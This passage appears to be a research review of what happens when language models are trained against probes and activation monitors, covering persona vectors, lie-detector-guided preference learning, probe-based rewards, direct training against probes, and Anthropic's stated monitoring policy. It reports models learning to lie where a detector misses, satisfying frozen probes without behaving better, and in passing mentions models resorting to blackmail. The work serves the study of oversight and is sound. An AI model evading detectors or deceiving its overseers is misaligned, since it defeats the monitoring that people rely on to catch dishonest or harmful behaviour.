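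A considerable drawback of this protection is that it can also stop the model from learning harmless things. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters to see whether a protected model would still learn to use capitals. An unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. With the vector at $\epsilon = 2$ this fell to 50.8%, and at higher strengths the model hardly learned to use capitals.

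The results also varied a lot between traits and models. The vector lowered the score for making things up only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, it left the evil score at 55.8, while inoculation prompting, which needs no access to activations, brought it down to 0.9. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to be evil to the training prompts and removes it afterwards. It was much less effective at reducing a trait that the model already had. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several defences and concludes that no method is yet known to prevent emergent misalignment robustly without considerable downsides.

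Grant and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to Goodfire's pirate example. They deleted only the part of the gradient that pointed along the evil vector, and the model still became about as evil, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0. This supports McGrath's claim that simply deleting an unwanted direction from the gradient fails. When they instead forced that part of the gradient to point away from evil, the model scored 0.5, but doing this for more than one pass through the data made the model incoherent.

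They didn't test the vector as a detector, but one of their measurements gives a reason to worry about using it as one. After training with the vector, the model's activations pointed less towards evil than the original model's, even though it now gave some evil answers and the original gave almost none. A monitor that relied on the average reading along this direction would therefore have rated the more evil model as less evil. The experiment doesn't show whether a probe could still have distinguished the model's evil answers from its harmless ones, or found evil along another direction.

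### When a lie detector makes models honest

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, studied a more dangerous case than deleting or adding concepts, because the models could gain by telling lies that a detector missed.

The researchers built a collection of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

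The researchers assumed that most raters would prefer a lie unless something exposed it. They used 5% of the data to train a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used the probe to flag lies for more careful review. A lie that the probe missed scored 2, a truthful answer scored 1, and a lie that the probe flagged scored −1. These scores determined which answers counted as preferred in the training data, and the probe had no other role in training.

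A simple calculation shows what to expect from a model that can't tell which lies will be caught. If the probe catches a share $p$ of lies, the average score for lying is

$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

This is less than 1, the score for a truthful answer, once the probe catches more than a third of lies. But models trained by reinforcement learning lied in over 85% of their answers when the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies, evidently because they had learned which kinds of lie it missed. With a probe that caught 95% of lies, one model lied in only 8% of its answers.

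The training method mattered too. A model in reinforcement learning tries out its own answers, so it can discover lies that the detector misses. Models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead learn from pairs of answers written beforehand, and they lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors.

A third influence was the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Researchers measure this distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. When the probe caught around 70% of lies, the model stayed almost fully honest with a strong penalty, but with a weak one it lied in about 90% of its answers. Cundy and Gleave doubt that companies could use such a strong penalty on leading models, because reasoning models are now trained with weaker and weaker penalties.

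After training, the researchers tested the probe by running it on the original model's activations while that model read the trained model's answers. In one case where 93% of answers were lies, almost all the lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of the lies but caused more false alarms. The experiment doesn't show whether a probe fitted to the trained model's own activations would have worked.

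In 2026 Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI used deception probes to discourage cheating in reinforcement learning. The results again ranged from better behaviour to evading the probes, depending on the probe, the training algorithm and the penalty for changing the model.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports the Goodfire experiment that used probes as rewards. The aim was to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model makes up) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Checking every factual claim with a web search is expensive, but the model's activations often indicate whether a claim is likely to be true.

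The researchers trained one probe to find factual claims in a long answer and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the reward combined these scores with the model's own ratings of whether the text was readable and relevant. The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model.

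Goodfire reports 58% fewer hallucinations, but training the weights accounts for only part of this:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10 |
| Seeing its earlier corrections makes it more careful in the rest of the answer | 35 |
| It successfully corrects or retracts claims | 13 |

The last two depend on probes that keep running while the model answers questions, and on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. When researchers used the same monitoring on the untrained model and placed its corrections in its answers, the reduction was about 31%. So a developer could get roughly half the benefit by using the probes only as monitors.

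The other results still make a fair case for training on internals. Running the reward probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large model with web search. The probes also picked out good corrections much better than Gemma did when prompted to grade its own corrections, which suggests that Gemma's activations contained information that its grades didn't reflect.

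Prasad and colleagues then ran the reward probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy. The probes were just as good at choosing successful corrections, although this was a single training run. The result agrees with Goodfire's broader claim that such probes can keep working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Probes can keep working more easily here than they would with deception, because a false correction that fooled the probe would have received no more reward than a good one. Cundy and Gleave's models, by contrast, received more reward for an undetected lie than for the truth.

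The probe that detects false claims gives slightly more independent evidence, because its score never entered the reward. On the trained model's own answers, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% of all false claims. Without the same figures for the original model, nobody can tell whether training made the probe less accurate. An outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both labelled the probes' training examples and judged the final answers, so any consistent mistakes it makes could make the method look better than it is.

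### Training directly against probes

A September 2026 study, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), tested the kind of training that worried people most. Its researchers, at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, let the gradient run through the probes and gave the model no other signal about how to behave:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\;1+z_k(h_t)\right) + \beta L_{\text{KL}}$$

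Here $z_k(h_t)$ is probe $k$'s score at token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $K$ is the number of probes. A positive score indicates harm or dishonesty, and the first part of the loss reaches zero once every score is −1 or lower. The second part limits changes to the model's answers to ordinary requests.

When the researchers froze the probes, the model quickly learned to satisfy them without behaving much better, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's warning. The probe loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the model's answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

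The results were much better when the researchers updated the probes after each change to the model. They trained two models that readily answered harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and both became much less harmful. They also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty. Its honesty score on a test of whether models contradict their stated beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe, without much loss of general ability.

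The honest answers were coherent. Qwen, for example, began to challenge a user who wanted an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The answers to harmful requests were stranger, because the probes had specified what to avoid but not what a good answer would be. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of these requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama said that a "bomb" was a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers, especially from Mistral, were empty or garbled.

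For the harmlessness training, the researchers compared the method with DPO on matched pairs of harmful and harmless answers. On Mistral, training against probes gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than DPO with small amounts of data, but DPO caught up at 5,000 pairs. The probe-trained models also resisted several standard attacks, but these attacks weren't designed with the probes in mind, so resisting them doesn't establish that the models are secure.

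To see whether the concepts were still detectable, the researchers trained new linear probes on the finished models. The new probes for harmfulness had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for probes on the two original models. The new probes for dishonesty had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original models. Harmfulness also remained detectable after training against frozen probes, even though those probes no longer worked.

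This answers two of Nanda's questions, at least for these models. A new probe can still work after a model is trained against a frozen one. The concepts also stayed readable after repeated updates, though he had feared they wouldn't. However, a frontier company would train for far longer, and the effects might accumulate.

Those AUROC figures also don't fully measure what an auditor needs, because they come from labelled examples like those used to train the probes. A model that still recognises dishonesty in such examples might represent its own lies differently. A stricter test would collect the lies the trained model still tells and measure how many a new probe catches. It would also try a different kind of tool, such as an activation oracle.

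### Detectors also age without a penalty

If an old probe stops working after training, the model hasn't necessarily learned to evade it, because ordinary training also changes activations. *Represented but misread* (November 2026) examines how well probes transfer from a base model to its post-trained version when no detector was used in the training.

The researchers tested whether the models represented who or what had written a passage. Probes fitted to the base model still worked on the later model at the passage's own tokens. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, they carried over only partly, and for one model on one collection of texts they hardly worked. New probes could still find the information there, but in four of the six model families they worked less well than before on at least one collection.

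Measuring the damage from training against a probe therefore requires a second model trained similarly but without the probe. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers compared their new probes with probes on the original models. That comparison showed that little had changed, but if detection had become much worse, they couldn't have said how much of the decline was due to the penalty.

### Guiding what a model learns and penalising a detector's score

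Nanda expects interpretability to work best in training when it guides what a model generalises from its data, because training is then less likely to teach the model to work around it. If that is right, guiding generalisation this way should also damage detectors less than adding a penalty based on their scores.

| Experiment | How internals entered training | Effect on behaviour | Check on detectors |
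|---|---|---|---|
| Casademunt and colleagues | Deleted unwanted concepts | Misaligned answers fell about tenfold | No result to compare |
| Grant and colleagues | Added the unwanted trait's vector | Evil fell from 91.7 to 33.3, with weak results for some other traits | Didn't test the vector as a detector |
| Cundy and Gleave | Lie detector influenced which answers counted as preferred | From mostly honest to over 85% lies | Old probe retained some signal at a lower threshold |
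| Prasad and colleagues | Rewarded the model using probes on a frozen copy | 10% fewer hallucinations from the change in the model alone | Reward probes still worked |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | Penalised probe scores through the gradient | Little improvement with frozen probes, large with updated ones | New probes worked about as well as before |

The comparison gives the hypothesis some support on behaviour. Deleting concepts worked well, and the clearest failures came from frozen probes and from lie detectors that missed too many lies. But adding a trait's vector barely helped with some traits, and penalties that used updated probes made a model considerably more honest.

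The positive checks on detectors all come from experiments that used a detector's score, because those researchers expected problems and looked for them. The two guidance methods may well do less damage to detectors, but the experiments on them don't show this, and the evil vector's misleading reading is a reason to check.

The results fit another explanation at least as well. Evasion seems most likely when bad behaviour earns more reward than good behaviour, or when the model can lower a detector's score by slightly changing its activations. Bad behaviour earned more reward in Cundy and Gleave's setup, and training by gradient against a frozen probe lets the model lower the score this way. Neither condition held in Goodfire's setup, because the model gained nothing extra from a false correction and couldn't change the frozen copy. Neither held in concept deletion, because the model could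 write insecure code without becoming harmful in general and had no score to lower.

If this is right, it is more useful to ask what a model would gain by defeating a method, and how easily it could do so, than to ask whether the method guides or penalises. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same data, each with a different method, and stopping when the copies behave equally well. People could then examine all the copies using detectors that weren't used in the training.

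### What developers say they do

Anthropic gives the clearest statement from a frontier company in its risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, where it says it does not train against "any chains-of-thought or activations-based monitoring, with two exceptions". Both exceptions concern the chain of thought. Some training data from earlier models had passed through filters that could read the chain of thought, and a technical error exposed it to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

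Anthropic also keeps its audits and its monitoring of training and deployment out of the training process. When one of them reveals a subtle problem, the company builds a small separate test that reproduces it, uses that test to develop a fix, and then trains on data that differs from both. It tries to find the cause before training on a fix, and finding it took several months for models that resorted to blackmail. It has deliberately left some problems alone, including models that report wrongdoing to outsiders, because it hasn't done that analysis.

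This is close to what people who want held-out checks have asked for, though the monitoring results still influence training indirectly. The statement also leaves room for methods that don't use a monitor's score, such as adding a persona vector during training. The company says that, as a backup, it uses inoculation prompting, which works on the same principle without editing the activations.

A policy also has to guard against ordinary engineering mistakes. The error in Mythos Preview's training also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Opus 4.6 had already had a separate, smaller error of the same kind, and argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after finding it. Claude Opus 4's chain of thought had been exposed too, apparently because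 Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether preventing this was a priority.

Anthropic doesn't know how much the latest error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. If a company accidentally included a probe's score in the reward, the damage could be even harder to notice.
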